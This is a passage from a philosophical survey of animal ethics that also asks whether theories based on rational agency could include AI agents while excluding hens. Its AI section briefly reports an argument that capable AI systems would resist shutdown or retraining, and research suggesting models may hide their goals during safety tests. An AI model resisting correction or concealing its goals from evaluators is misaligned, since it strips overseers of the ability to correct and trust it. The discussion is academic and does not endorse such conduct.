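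Even proof that cruelty to animals dulls sympathy for people would not make Kant's explanation of why it is wrong a good one. If beating a lifelike toy dog dulled a man's sympathy just as much, Kant's argument would imply that it was just as wrong, although the toy feels nothing. In their 1974 article *Kant's Treatment of Animals*, Alexander Broadie and Elizabeth Pybus took the conflict with ordinary moral views about animals as a reason to reject Kant's rationalism altogether.

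Kant also has to explain why cruelty to a "thing" should affect how we treat persons. He answers that animals are analogues of humanity. A dog's long service resembles human merit, so rewarding it strengthens our habit of rewarding people. *Reconsidering the Status of Animals in Kant's Ethics* (2004) objects that if the analogy is a mistake, Kant should advise us to stop making it. The blog post *Kant on Our Duty to Animals* (2018) defends him, arguing that someone who treats a dog's loyalty as worthless gives us reason to wonder how much they value loyalty in people.

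But that defence also helps Korsgaard. She argues that if animals are enough like us to be victims of cruelty, the objections to cruelty towards humans also apply to cruelty towards animals. It becomes harder to explain why only the human victim is wronged the more closely animals resemble us.

### Korsgaard's argument for duties to animals

Korsgaard begins with a gap in Kant's argument about lawmaking. In his political philosophy, Kant counts women, children and servants as "passive citizens", who cannot vote but whom the law protects. If only men can vote and they pass a law guaranteeing everyone free speech, a woman can still demand that a man obey it, though she had no part in making it. In the same way, animals might have claims on us under moral laws that they did not make.

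Korsgaard therefore distinguishes two senses of "end in itself". In the active sense, an end in itself is a being that makes laws for itself and others through its choices. In the passive sense, it is a creature whose good everyone must treat as worth pursuing. Adult humans are ends in both senses, and Korsgaard thinks animals are ends in the passive sense.

So far this shows only that duties to animals are possible. Kant's best-known test, which asks whether everyone could act on the same principle, does not establish them. The test rules out making false promises to get money, because nobody would believe such promises if everyone in need made them. But it does not rule out hunting for sport, which would still work if everyone did it. Korsgaard thinks the fault lies in the test, because it also fails to rule out many kinds of violence against humans.

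Korsgaard relies instead on the view that value is "tethered", which means that anything good is good for someone and anything important is important to someone. A bone may be good for a dog and useless to its owner, and on this view there is no further question of how good it is in itself. Korsgaard infers that humans cannot simply be more important than animals, because there is no neutral point of view from which to rank them. She also rejects Singer's practice of adding up benefits across individuals, because a total of many creatures' pleasures need not be good for anyone.

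Her argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. People can ask whether a goal is worth pursuing, so they cannot rationally pursue it unless they take it to be good.
2. No goal is good independently of the creatures it is good for. All we have to start from is that some things are good or bad for us.
3. When we choose to pursue those things, we treat them as good absolutely, or from everyone's point of view. We expect others not to interfere without an important reason, and even to help us if we need it.
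4. We thereby treat ourselves as ends in the passive sense, and we do so because we are creatures for whom things can be good or bad.
5. Much of what is good for us, such as food, comfort and freedom from pain, is good for us as animals and not as lawmakers.
6. Things can also be good or bad for other animals.
7. To be consistent, we must treat them as ends in themselves too.

Korsgaard uses "animals" to mean beings with pleasant or unpleasant experiences, so jellyfish and sponges may not qualify. In her 2004 lecture, she admitted she was tempted to go further, since plants can also do well or badly, but she did not insist on it.

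She concludes that we should not eat animals, even from humane farms, or use them in scientific experiments. In *Medical Research on Animals and the Question of Moral Standing*, she applies this to medical experiments that are painful, invasive or fatal. She would still allow people to keep pets and working animals, provided this is compatible with the animals' good and social institutions do not leave them wholly at their owners' mercy. On Birch's reading, she thinks autonomy, which animals lack, is what makes ownership wrong.

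Birch sees a tension in Korsgaard's view, which allows owners to neuter pets that otherwise live well but forbids farmers to painlessly kill animals that have lived well. Korsgaard could reply that a creature's good is essentially the same as its life, so killing takes away all of it, while neutering takes away only part. But she also counts reproduction as part of an organism's basic function, so she would need to explain why people may sacrifice that part of an animal's good for their own convenience.

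### Do rational beings have to value sentience?

Critics have attacked several steps of the argument. Birch doubts the first, because he thinks he could eat a cake while regarding it as bad to do so and be no less rational for it. He adds that Korsgaard needs a stronger claim, that we must see a goal as good before we choose it. Otherwise our choice could be what makes the goal good, and only our capacity for choice would need to have value.

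In *Further Thoughts on Fellow Creatures*, Godfrey-Smith (2021) disputes the third step. He thinks "good from everyone's point of view" is ambiguous. If a thief takes some poorly guarded possessions, the owner can see why this makes sense for anyone in the thief's position, and might even do the same, but it does not follow that the owner has any reason to want the theft to succeed. Korsgaard needs our goals to be part of a good that everyone has reason to share, but acting rationally commits us only to thinking that others could see why our actions make sense.

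Korsgaard says that a rational choice must respect the standing of others as ends in themselves, and so must rest on a principle acceptable from anyone's point of view, which seems to rule out the theft. Godfrey-Smith answers that this requirement has the same ambiguity. The thief can recognise that his principle makes sense from anyone's point of view, including the owner's, and still take the possessions. The objection therefore threatens Korsgaard's case for duties to humans as much as her case for duties to animals. Godfrey-Smith agrees with her that farming and experimentation should change a great deal, but he does not think that rationality alone requires this.

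In *Korsgaard's Expanded Regress Argument*, Kahn replies to an essay in which Godfrey-Smith made a similar case. Kahn argues that Korsgaard's claim about interference holds only other things being equal, and that it is just one way to support the idea that we regard our goals as objectively good, so the idea could survive without it. This reply is fair, but it does not explain why others would have reason to support a goal just because it makes sense.

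The fifth step matters most for animals. Birch accepts that we can value ourselves as sentient beings, and that many of us do, but he denies that we must. Food, comfort and freedom from pain all help us to keep reasoning, so a strict Kantian could value them for that purpose alone. Sex for pleasure is harder to explain this way, but many rational people, including Kant, have seen no good in it.

This account of why people object to pain is strained, because someone who will die within the hour still wants relief, even if it will do little for their reasoning. But the example shows only that we value relief for its own sake, and Korsgaard has to show that nobody could act rationally without doing so. She calls the strict Kantian's restriction arbitrary. Birch replies that an arbitrary restriction may be unattractive but still leave rational action possible.

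Kahn raises the related possibility that we value our animal nature only because it is the animal nature of a rational being. Korsgaard thinks that anyone who said this would be lying or deceiving themselves. She compares them to a white man who claims to value only the freedom of white men. If he discovered that he was a black woman, he would hardly agree that his freedom had stopped mattering. She also asks the objector to imagine that they are about to lose their reason and can decide now whether someone will torture them afterwards, and asks whether they could honestly say that the torture won't matter.

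Kahn thinks some people could. He tells his students about a similar case, devised by the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which someone wipes your memory and then tortures you. Only a handful say they should be afraid. This is weak evidence, because the students may think the victim would no longer be them but still think the torture matters. Kahn's comparison with corpses is better. People care what happens to their bodies after death, but they don't regard corpses as ends in themselves. Their concern for their bodies after they lose their reason could likewise be concern for what once belonged to a rational being.

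His most serious objection concerns Korsgaard's earlier argument that our goals get their value from our power of rational choice, which alone is unconditionally good. If so, animal interests would seem to have value only when a rational being has them. Korsgaard can answer that reason enables us to make moral laws but does not determine whom they protect. This answer is coherent, and the example of passive citizens supports it. But it leaves people free to make laws that protect only rational beings, so she has not shown that excluding animals is inconsistent.

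### Other ways to include animals

In *Kantian Ethics and our Duties to Nonhuman Animals*, Kahn argues that many animals, including pigs, cows and chickens, are rational, so we owe them duties on Kant's own terms. He points out that they share an evolutionary history with humans and have similar brains and behaviour. He also cites experiments in which dogs given inescapable electric shocks later stopped trying to escape even when they could. Kahn finds it hard to see how violations of autonomy could have this effect on a being without reason. He adds that we should be suspicious of the belief that animals lack reason, because people benefit from holding it.

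The evidence shows sophisticated minds, but Kant's standard requires a being to examine the principles on which it acts. A dog can learn that its efforts make no difference without doing this. If Kahn lowered the standard to include the dog, he would have to explain why a less demanding capacity gives a being the value that Kant reserved for self-government.

As Kahn summarises it, Allen Wood argues instead that fully respecting rational nature includes respecting its fragments and precursors in beings that are not themselves rational. An animal's ability to learn and pursue goals might be such a fragment. Wood's argument avoids Korsgaard's difficult claim that rational agents must value sentience, because reason remains the source of value. The drawback is that pain seems to matter only through its connection with something like reason, although a creature with very little of that capacity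 might suffer a great deal.

### Two opposed Kantian verdicts

A survey of ethical theories cannot treat Kantianism as a single position. Kant accepts the first claim on the ladder, that gratuitous cruelty is wrong. He rejects the rest, though he condemns certain uses of animals. Korsgaard accepts the first three claims, and the fifth for killing and many kinds of use. She comes close to accepting the fourth, because tethered value leaves no neutral standpoint from which human interests count for more. In 2004, though, she left open whether a richer sense of self could make it worse to mistreat some creatures than others.

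As an interpretation of Kant, the exclusion of animals is much better supported. Kant states it repeatedly, and Korsgaard says her own conclusion goes against what he thought. Sebo concedes the same in *A Critique of the Kantian Theory of Indirect Duties to Animals* (2014), where he argues that Kantian ethics entails animal rights. Sargentis goes further in *Kant on our duties regarding animals*, arguing that adding direct duties to animals would violate basic principles of Kant's moral theory.

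Korsgaard's conclusion about animals is better ethics than Kant's. Kant's argument about lawmaking does not show that we may treat everyone outside the group of lawmakers as a mere means, and his account of cruelty leaves out what cruelty does to the victim. But Korsgaard has not proved that every rational agent is committed to her view. Her view is convincing mainly because of the idea that pain is bad for whoever feels it, whether or not they can reason. Singer starts from much the same idea, so her agreement with him is weaker evidence for animals' moral standing than it would be if she had derived that standing from rational agency alone.

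## Theories that could include AI agents but exclude animals

Carruthers would give moral standing to a rational Martian, and Kant's principle would protect one too. Neither theory requires the Martian to be able to feel anything. This mattered little in practice while every known rational agent could also feel pleasure and pain, but an AI system might be rational without feeling either.

A theory could grant moral standing only to beings that can set their own ends, respond to reasons and keep agreements. It could then include an AI system, which might do all of this without having any experiences, but exclude a hen, which can suffer but cannot weigh reasons or make a promise.

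The argument depends on rational agency being both sufficient for moral standing, which would include the AI system, and necessary for it, which would exclude the hen. Recent defenders of standing for non-sentient AI mostly accept that agency is sufficient without accepting that it is necessary.

### Degrees of agency

Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024) argue in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will have moral standing by about 2035. One route to moral standing is consciousness, and the other is "robust agency", which has several levels. An intentional agent pursues goals through beliefs, desires and intentions. A reflective agent can also endorse or reject those states, as when a smoker wants a cigarette but wishes they didn't. A rational agent can also assess whether its beliefs and desires are justified, and can adopt principles as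 rules of conduct.

Each level provides a different reason to grant moral standing. Satisfying a being's desires arguably makes its life go better, even if it never experiences the satisfaction. Some philosophers similarly think we might harm the dead by frustrating what they wanted. Reflective agents can care about how others relate to them. Rational agents can make agreements and, on Kantian views, deserve respect.

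Long and colleagues cite Voyager, a 2023 system in which a language model played the game Minecraft by setting its own goals, writing code to reach them and saving the skills it learned. They think the chance that such systems have moral standing is too high for AI companies to ignore, but they do not conclude that the systems have it. They call agency a "more controversial" basis for moral standing than consciousness.

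The same levels of agency could also qualify animals for moral consideration. Long and colleagues think many animals have limited forms of all of them. In *Agential value*, Delon treats agency as a source of standing in its own right and holds that many non-humans have standing. A hen looking for somewhere to nest probably has a desire and some belief about how to satisfy it, which would make it an intentional agent. Only a test at the rational level, such as Kant's or Scanlon's, clearly excludes the hen.

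### Self-government and justification

For Kant, an AI system would be an end in itself only if it could examine the principles it acts on and govern itself by them. In the University of Kansas' *AI can imitate morality without actually possessing it, new philosophy study finds*, Oluwaseun Damilola Sanwoolu argues that the neural networks behind current language models can form such principles and take morally relevant facts into account, but that this doesn't make them moral agents. In *Kant and the Question of Moral Judgment*, León adds that AI systems lack transcendental freedom, Kant's term for a will that prior causes do not determine, and serve only ends set by their programmers.

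The point about programmers would also count against humans, since parents and schools shape what people value. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) make this reply in *Artificial Persons* and argue that an agent needs only the ability to revise the values it began with. The point about freedom is harder to assess, because Kant did not think we could observe such freedom in humans either. A Kantian who credits other people with freedom because they seem to reason needs grounds for denying it to a machine that seems to reason just as well.

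Korsgaard's version of Kantianism would give a hen moral consideration, because things can be good or bad for it. A non-sentient AI system would be a strange case for her, because it would be a lawmaker in Kant's sense but have no good of its own for moral laws to protect.

A follower of Scanlon would ask whether it makes sense to justify ourselves to the AI system. It does only if the system has beliefs and intentions that it could defend with reasons. If beliefs and intentions are just states that represent the world and guide action, the system could have them without feeling anything. In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) argues that a being can act and respond to moral reasons without being conscious. Such a system could object to a principle and consider our reply, whereas the hen could do neither.

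Howells-Whitaker and Lazar develop a related argument from Rawls's later work. In *Political Liberalism*, a person is anyone with two "moral powers", the capacity for a sense of justice and the capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of the good. They argue that neither power requires sentience. Someone can argue that a public expense is unfair without mentioning anybody's feelings, and an AI agent devoted to science could pursue that goal by using an income to buy computing power. They do not think any current system has both powers, and they expect developers would have to build these powers in deliberately.

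Howells-Whitaker and Lazar then imagine AI agents that have obeyed a society's rules and helped to produce its wealth. If people refused the agents a share because the agents felt nothing, the terms would amount to "you may put in but you cannot take out". The example is powerful, but a laying hen also contributes and gets little in return. For Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, the difference is that the AI agents can ask for a justification and offer one in return. They exclude animals from justice but not from morality, since they hope that a just society would treat animals humanely.

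### Standing through power

In the tradition of Hobbes and Gauthier, a being's moral standing depends on what others can gain by cooperating with it or lose by fighting it. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, describe how a bargain with AI systems might work, although they write about law, not moral standing. They consider systems that are at least as capable as humans and have different goals. The owner of such a system would want to shut it down or retrain it, and the system would have reason to resist.

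In their model, humans and AI systems can each attack the other side or ignore it. Each side gets 3,000 points if both ignore each other and 1,000 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other side gets nothing. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer peace to mutual attack. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

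Salib and Goldstein propose to avoid conflict between humans and AI systems by letting the systems make contracts, hold property and sue people who harm them, much as companies can. Trade benefits both sides and can go on indefinitely, so in the long run it can be worth more than anything either side could seize by force.

They think protecting AI systems from deletion and reprogramming, much as cruelty laws protect animals, would work less well on its own. Humans give something up by providing this protection, so the AI systems would expect them to withdraw it eventually. Whether it works also depends on the exact payoffs. If a one-sided attack earned 3,999 points instead of 5,000, humans could not treat the systems well enough to secure their obedience and still gain more than by leaving them alone.

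Salib and Goldstein do not claim that AI systems deserve these rights. They write that it "does not matter at all" whether the systems are conscious or have moral standing, because the risk depends on how they behave. *Prudential rights for strategically capable AI* (2026) similarly defends limits on coercing and deleting AI systems that can threaten or bargain, even if people remain unconvinced that the systems have standing. Only someone who already accepts a theory like Gauthier's can use this reasoning to argue for standing.

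The hen is left out of the bargain because humans can take its eggs without its agreement and it cannot retaliate. Salib and Goldstein cite factory farming as evidence that people rarely grant rights out of goodwill when doing so requires sacrifice. An AI system's claim to rights would grow with the danger it posed, and could disappear if engineers found an easy way to control the system. This may be a sensible safety policy, but it is a poor account of who matters for their own sake.

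### Can we wrong an agent that has no welfare?

Many philosophers doubt that a system without feelings can be wronged. Lee, in *Consciousness Makes Things Matter*, argues that only conscious beings can be better or worse off. Smithies, in *Affective Consciousness and Moral Status*, argues that moral standing requires some capacity for conscious feeling. If they are right, an AI agent that isn't conscious would lose nothing by being deleted, even if it had many unfinished projects.

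One reply is that frustrated desires are bad for whoever has them, conscious or not. Another, in Mogensen's *Once More Without Feeling* (2025), uses the philosopher Warren Quinn's distinction between the "morality of humanity", which concerns the welfare of others, and the "morality of respect", which protects a rational agent's authority to direct its own life. If we secretly block a friend's foolish investment, we may wrong them even though we leave them richer. Mogensen thinks we could wrong an autonomous being in this way even if nothing could be good or bad for it.

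The investment example shows that respect and welfare can conflict in someone who has both, but not that there would be reason to respect an agent for whom nothing could ever go well or badly. One reason to let adults make their own mistakes is that they have to live with the results. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar answer that it would be paternalistic to tell an agent that its chosen goals cannot be good for it. But paternalism means overriding someone's judgment about their own good, and the critics deny that this agent has a good to judge. Mogensen also acknowledges plausible views on which autonomy requires consciousness. If those views are right, an autonomous agent without feelings might be impossible. The case for the AI agent is therefore weaker than the case for the hen, whose pain is bad for it on almost any view.

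### Behaviour as evidence of agency

It is also hard to tell whether an AI system is really an agent. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) argue that current systems only appear to be agents, because they work within rigid, pre-programmed objectives. That description does not fit Voyager well, which chose many of its own goals. But developers train language models on human writing, so a model can produce fluent reasons for its actions even if those reasons did not guide them.

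Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think the right behaviour is enough, provided it is reliable. They ask what "real" understanding would add to an agent's ability to cooperate fairly. This is a good answer to someone who thinks understanding must come with a special feeling, but it gives less help in judging a particular system, because a sense of justice means following fair principles even when it is inconvenient. Salib and Goldstein cite research suggesting that AI models may hide their goals during safety tests, so a system could pass such tests and still lack the disposition they were meant to detect.

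### Does the result refute the theory?

Some philosophers would reject any theory that counted a machine without feelings as a person. Lazar briefly defended this response in 2023, but now prefers to accept the possibility of artificial persons and rethink what they and humans would owe each other.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that adding a sentience requirement to Rawls's theory has an odd result of its own. Suppose a non-sentient AI system has both moral powers, and an upgrade gives it as much feeling as a shrimp. Under the amended theory, that small change would raise it from the status of a chair to that of a full citizen. But a small change can have a large effect when every other condition is already met, as when the last required signature brings a treaty into force. Feeling might likewise complete the agent's standing, because its projects would then matter to it.

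Excluding the hen is a more serious problem for these theories than including the AI agent. If only rational agents have standing, someone who burns a hen for fun does not wrong the hen. Mogensen avoids this conclusion by letting either welfare or autonomy confer standing. Carruthers cannot simply do the same, because his contractors do not need to include the hen.

### Four beings and no shared order

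A being could also have feelings without agency. McMahan (2021) describes individuals that feel pleasure and pain but have no memory, desires, intentions or hopes. An AI system like this could suffer without being able to want the suffering to stop. The table compares this system with a hen, a newborn baby and a non-sentient AI agent that can reason and keep agreements.

| Being | Can it feel? | Does it act on beliefs and desires? | Can it assess reasons? | Can it bargain or threaten? |
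|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hen | Yes | Probably | No | No |
| Newborn baby | Yes | Doubtful | Not yet | No |
| Non-sentient AI agent | No | Yes, if these need no feelings | Yes | Yes, if it is powerful enough |
| Sentient AI without agency | Yes | No | No | No |

A sentience test includes every being in the table except the AI agent, which is the only one to pass a test of present rational agency. Rawls includes the baby by counting its potential to develop the moral powers. This criterion does not include humans who will never develop those powers, and it might include an AI system halfway through its training.

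A Kantian could include AI agents and leave out hens, and a utilitarian who cared about every shrimp could still leave out an AI agent that kept all its promises. These theories don't fit the image of a circle that expands from humans to mammals, birds and finally AI systems, because on that image any theory that included AI agents would also include hens. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar suggest replacing the circle with a "moral Venn diagram", though they are thinking of the different rights that human and artificial persons might have.

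Persuading a Kantian to include AI agents would therefore do nothing for hens. By Sebo's argument from uncertainty, someone unsure which test is right has some reason to give all four beings consideration, but that does not settle whose interests come first. For example, if the law let AI agents hold property, one could own a battery farm. A theory based only on rational agency would give moral standing to the owner and none to the hens, and a theory based only on sentience would do the opposite.

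## Virtue ethics on cruelty, compassion and the use of animals

To decide how to treat a dog, virtue ethicists first ask what someone of good character would do in their situation, and why. Virtues are good character traits, such as compassion and honesty, and vices are bad ones, such as cruelty and greed. Contractualists and Kantians instead start with what kind of being the dog is, particularly whether it can reason or keep agreements. Virtue ethics goes back to Aristotle, and Rosalind Hursthouse is its best-known modern defender on the subject of animals.

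In *Virtue Ethics and the Treatment of Animals*, Hursthouse (2011) describes a virtue as a settled disposition to act well for the right reasons, with feelings and values to match. Someone who visits a friend in hospital only because it is the right thing to do lacks the right reason, which is that the friend might want company. For practical guidance, she relies on what she calls "v-rules", such as "Do what is compassionate" and "do not do what is cruel". Applying these rules takes judgment. For example, a child may be shocked to see an adult wring the neck of a bird mauled by the cat, even though this is the compassionate thing to do.

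### Doing without moral status

Hursthouse argues that virtue ethicists do not need to settle the moral status of animals. The question arises for people who hold a principle such as "respect the rights of every X", because they have to know which beings are Xs. Virtue ethicists can apply v-rules, which are rules based on virtues and vices, such as "do not be cruel", without answering it, because anyone who understands the word "cruel" already knows that people can be cruel to cats.

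Hursthouse also thinks that rankings by status are a poor guide to action. In *Applying Virtue Ethics to Our Treatment of the Other Animals* (2006), she imagines that her house is on fire with her cat inside. She outranks the cat on any usual scale of mental capacities, which suggests that she should not risk her life for it. But she has taken responsibility for this cat, so going back for it might be a good decision if the risk is fairly low and nobody would be devastated by her death.

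On her view, favouring our own species is like favouring our own family. Parents may give a birthday party for their own child and not for the neighbour's, but they must not ignore the neighbour's child when it is alone and in distress. Similarly, someone may leave a dog in a burning building to save a baby, but not to get to a party on time.

These examples count against a fixed ranking of beings, but not against moral standing. Hursthouse herself says the good of other animals is worth pursuing for its own sake, so she effectively gives them moral standing without calling it that.

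### A cat, a chicken and a cow

Torturing a cat for fun is the simplest case. Regan and some other philosophers think an act is cruel only if the person enjoys the suffering or is indifferent to it. Hursthouse replies that this describes a cruel person, and that a cruel act is just the infliction of unnecessary suffering, so a torturer who wept throughout would still be acting cruelly. She therefore condemns the act for what it does to the cat, whereas Carruthers condemns it for what it reveals about attitudes to people. She does not need to call the act unjust, and she thinks justice, in the strict sense involving rights, applies only between human persons.

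Hursthouse considers which virtues and vices are involved in buying factory-farmed chicken. It is dishonest to deny that the birds suffer, and callous to know it and not care. A shopper who has never hurt an animal may not be cruel, but compassion requires more than avoiding cruelty. Hursthouse compares the shopper to someone who takes care never to own slaves but enjoys the products of slave labour, and who could hardly claim to be just. She also considers temperance, the virtue of enjoying physical pleasures in ways consistent with the other virtues. She admits that meat gives her enormous pleasure, and concludes that pursuing that pleasure when animals suffer for it is greedy.

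Hursthouse says that a compassionate person is not willingly party to cruelty, whether or not refusing to take part changes anything. Her argument therefore still applies if, as she thinks, one person's supermarket shopping will not affect any farm animal. That lack of effect is awkward for a utilitarian who judges each act by its own consequences.

Her verdict depends on circumstances. She sees no lack of compassion in people who eat whatever an aid agency gives them, or in someone stranded in the Australian outback who kills a rabbit to stay alive. Even a vegetarian might politely eat soup made with meat stock at a friend's dinner, though she thinks avoiding the subject for too long would show a lack of courage.

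The third case is a cow that lives on good pasture with its herd, receives treatment when ill, and dies quickly. Hursthouse's main argument against cheap meat is that the farms that produce it are cruel, so it does not apply here. She also appeals to "respectful love", a concern for other creatures that recognises their lives as their own. On this view, the fact that a creature is alive is always a reason not to kill it, though another reason, such as hunger, can override it. A taste for beef seems a poor reason when there is plenty of other food, but a virtuous person might give more weight to a shared meal, a farming tradition, or the good life the cow has had.

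### Scruton's case for meat and hunting

In *Animal rights and wrongs*, the conservative philosopher Roger Scruton (1996) argues that eating sheep and beef cattle kept on English pastures is "positively right". He reasons that these animals live comfortably, die more easily than most people do, and exist only because people eat them.

Virtue is only one of four sources of morality in Scruton's account. The others are the moral law, sympathy and piety. The moral law consists of rights and duties and holds only between persons. By piety he means humility and gratitude towards a world we did not make. He thinks animals have no rights because they cannot take part in the give and take of moral life. But people who make an animal dependent on them take on a duty to give it a fulfilled life and an easy death. This is why he thinks it worse to keep tame rats for a terrier to kill than to let the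 terrier kill wild ones, even if the rats suffer equally.

Scruton condemns battery farms as firmly as Hursthouse does. He thinks anyone who could look at caged pigs without wanting to pull down the walls has lost sight of what it is to be a living animal. He adds that shoppers who let labels such as "farm fresh" deceive them lack an important part of virtue. Times Higher Education's *The morality of creature comfort* points out that his proposals would return farming to its prewar scale, and that this would be an unparalleled revolution in the treatment of animals.

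Scruton's argument about the cow is weaker. Parents who had a child to take its organs could not defend themselves by saying that the child would not otherwise have existed. Scruton would answer that the child, unlike the cow, belongs to a kind whose normal members are persons with rights. That may be a good answer, but it relies on a judgment about moral status, which Hursthouse hoped to avoid.

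Virtue ethicists disagree most sharply about hunting. Scruton says that fox-hunting preserves woods and hedgerows, kills the fox quickly, and delights the riders, horses and hounds. He would condemn riders who enjoyed the fox's suffering, but he thinks most of them take no pleasure in it and regard it as something they must accept to have their fun. He admits that the case remains open and depends on whether the hunt expresses virtue or vice.

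Hursthouse thinks respectful love rules out all killing for sport. In *Animal Rights*, Rowlands quotes her reply to the claim that hunting displays courage. She accuses the hunters of vainglory for imagining that a crowd of riders and hounds chasing one small animal is like the Trojan War. Rowlands thinks this is unfair to a rider who was a little scared and is glad to have faced the fear. But he points out that the same rider could go drag-hunting, in which the hounds follow an artificial scent. A good person will choose a way of showing courage that isn't callous if there is one.

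Drag-hunting would also keep the companionship and much of the excitement of the horses and hounds. It might not control foxes or give landowners the same reason to preserve hedgerows, but these practical questions about managing the countryside do not explain why killing a fox should be a sport.

Scruton's idea of necessary suffering is also too permissive. He calls the pain of a hooked fish necessary because angling is impossible without it. The same is true of the bull's pain in a bullfight, which Scruton himself finds hard to accept. Hursthouse counts suffering as necessary only if it secures some good that is worth the suffering, so on her test the sport itself needs a justification.

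A critic in the Oxford Centre for Animal Ethics' *Debating with Scruton in the TLS* similarly complains that Scruton endorsed the claim that nobody may impose heavy burdens on animals for a small human gain, and then defended hunting and fur farming. Wiggins, in *From piety to a cosmic order*, is more sympathetic but thinks Scruton's position is so open to development that it could become unrecognisable.

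Virtue ethics can therefore do much to settle the dispute over hunting, because the traits that Scruton admires do not require a kill. It does less to settle whether to kill the cow, because two people could agree about what compassion and temperance are and still disagree about whether enjoying beef is a good enough reason to end a contented life.

Rowlands tries to strengthen the case for animals by appealing to the virtue of mercy. He argues that someone who is kind only to those able to help or hurt them is acting from self-interest, so genuine kindness has to include the powerless, and animals are the clearest example. But a nurse might be devoted to helpless babies and care nothing for hens, and self-interest does not explain this pattern. To show that the nurse lacks mercy, Rowlands needs the further claim that hens matter too.

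### Does the animal's standing come first?

The same difficulty threatens virtue ethics as a whole when it tries to explain why cruelty to a cat is a vice. If cruelty is a vice because the cat's pain matters, then the cat has moral standing independently of virtue, and the theory seems to assume what it was supposed to explain. If cruelty is a vice because it damages the cruel person, the explanation leaves out the victim, as Kant's argument about hardened sympathy does.

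Hursthouse's remarks about language suggest one reply, that we can call torturing cats cruel without first proving that cats count morally, because that is what the word means. But the meaning of a word does not show that what it describes is bad. Insulting a god is blasphemous by definition, yet an atheist can accept the definition and see nothing wrong with the insult. Similarly, someone who thought that only people matter could agree that torturing cats is cruel but deny that this kind of cruelty is a vice.

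A better reply is to accept that the cat's pain is the primary reason to stop hurting it. A compassionate person stops because the cat is in pain, just as a good friend visits the hospital because the patient is lonely. They can act on that fact about the cat without a theory of which beings have which moral status. Compassion is the disposition to notice such facts and respond well to them. Hursthouse thinks that living virtuously is part of a good human life, but that is not what a virtuous person aims at. Exercising compassion means attending to the animal's good as worth pursuing.

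This reply removes the circle. Virtue ethicists who give it therefore accept the first two claims on the ladder, that gratuitous cruelty is wrong and that it wrongs the animal, for much the same reason as Singer does. They add a richer account of how to respond to suffering, but little independent evidence that an animal's suffering matters.

The third and fourth claims, about how much animals' interests weigh, are harder for them to avoid. Hursthouse lists four ways in which an experiment can be cruel:

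- Its aim is not worth having, as with new cosmetics.
- It has little or no chance of achieving its aim.
- Researchers could achieve the aim in a better way, for instance by pooling data or using computer models.
- The benefit is out of proportion to the suffering.

Only the last test requires a comparison between animals and people. Hursthouse thinks this comparison matters little in practice, because most of us cannot stop medical research whatever we conclude. We can sign petitions and join pressure groups, and some of us can sit on ethics committees. She admires the campaigner Henry Spira, who asked the cosmetics company Revlon to fund alternatives to the Draize test, which is performed on rabbits' eyes, instead of demanding an end to all animal testing. She has also found that students who are beginning to worry about animals use the claim that animals are morally equal to humans as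 an excuse to dismiss the whole subject.

This is sensible advice for campaigners, but it gives less guidance to members of an ethics committee. Hursthouse tells them to join forces against experiments whose benefits are doubtful or non-existent. They will also have to vote on painful experiments that have a good chance of curing a disease, where compassion for the mice conflicts with compassion for the patients. They cannot judge whether the benefit is proportionate without deciding how much the mice's suffering counts.

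Scruton instead proposes the test that nobody should do what only a callous person could do. He applies it to operations that destroy a higher mammal's ability to move, perceive or understand. But surgeons also have to harden themselves to cut into their patients, and we do not think worse of surgery for that. The experimenter's hardness is objectionable because of the harm to the animal, so this test also depends on a prior view of how much that harm matters.

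### Aristotle's ranking and Nussbaum's claims of justice

Aristotle did not draw Hursthouse's conclusions from his own theory. He thought that plants can grow and reproduce, animals can also perceive, and only humans can reason. In the *Politics*, he says that plants exist for the sake of animals and animals for the sake of humans. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he denies that there can be friendship or justice between a person and a horse or an ox. *Contemporary Debates on the Status of Animals* (2005) finds that modern virtue ethicists still tend to regard human capacities as superior. Hursthouse rejects this ranking. She says that human flourishing is the goal of a human life because a human being can live no other kind of life, and that this does not make human lives more valuable than others.

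The philosopher Martha Nussbaum keeps Aristotle's idea of flourishing but extends to animals the claims of justice that he denied them. She and the economist Amartya Sen developed the capabilities approach, which assesses lives by what individuals are able to do and be, rather than by their resources or satisfaction. In *Beyond Compassion and Humanity; Justice for Non-human Animals*, Nussbaum considers an Indian court's ruling on the treatment of circus animals and sees "no obvious reason" why justice should stop at the species barrier.

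Her book *Justice for Animals* (2023) develops this into a theory. OpenGlobalRights' *The right to strive in a changing world* summarises it as saying that an injustice occurs when someone wrongfully thwarts an animal's "significant striving", deliberately or through negligence. What an animal needs to flourish depends on its species. Asterisk's *The Virtue of Wonder* gives the example that dolphins need to be able to form social groups, while polar bears do not.

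On this view, the tortured cat has a claim against the torturer, whatever the act shows about his character. The hen has a claim to move about and forage, and a farmer who caged it would violate that claim even if he drugged it so that it felt no distress. A state could also enforce these claims by law, though it cannot make people compassionate.

It is less certain that a cow has a claim not to be killed young. Nussbaum's list of human capabilities includes not dying prematurely. If a cow's activities also extend into the future, even a painless death cuts them short, so killing it young needs a serious justification. Scruton, by contrast, thinks the age at which farmers kill their animals is "more a question of economics than of morals".

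Nussbaum thinks her theory and utilitarianism cover nearly the same animals. According to Asterisk, she argues that pleasure and pain evolved to help animals choose flexibly between goals, so the creatures that strive are also the ones that can suffer. She disagrees with utilitarians mainly about what those animals are owed. Farm animals engineered to feel nothing would have no claims under Nussbaum's theory, but Hursthouse thinks that creating them for guilt-free meat would still be arrogant and self-indulgent.

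Hursthouse and Nussbaum also differ over predators. Hursthouse quotes Nussbaum's earlier hope for "the gradual supplanting of the natural by the just", and calls such projects another form of human arrogance. She says respectful love means leaving wild animals to live their own kind of life. That is wise where interference would do more harm than good, but an antelope suffers no less because a lion's attack is natural. Nussbaum can count that suffering as a reason to act, but her theory gives claims to both the lion, which needs to hunt, and the antelope, which needs to live. OpenGlobalRights' *Justice for Animals* argues that she never provides a consistent set of principles for practical questions about animals, and she most needs them for conflicts like this one.

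## Care ethics and obligations that depend on relationships

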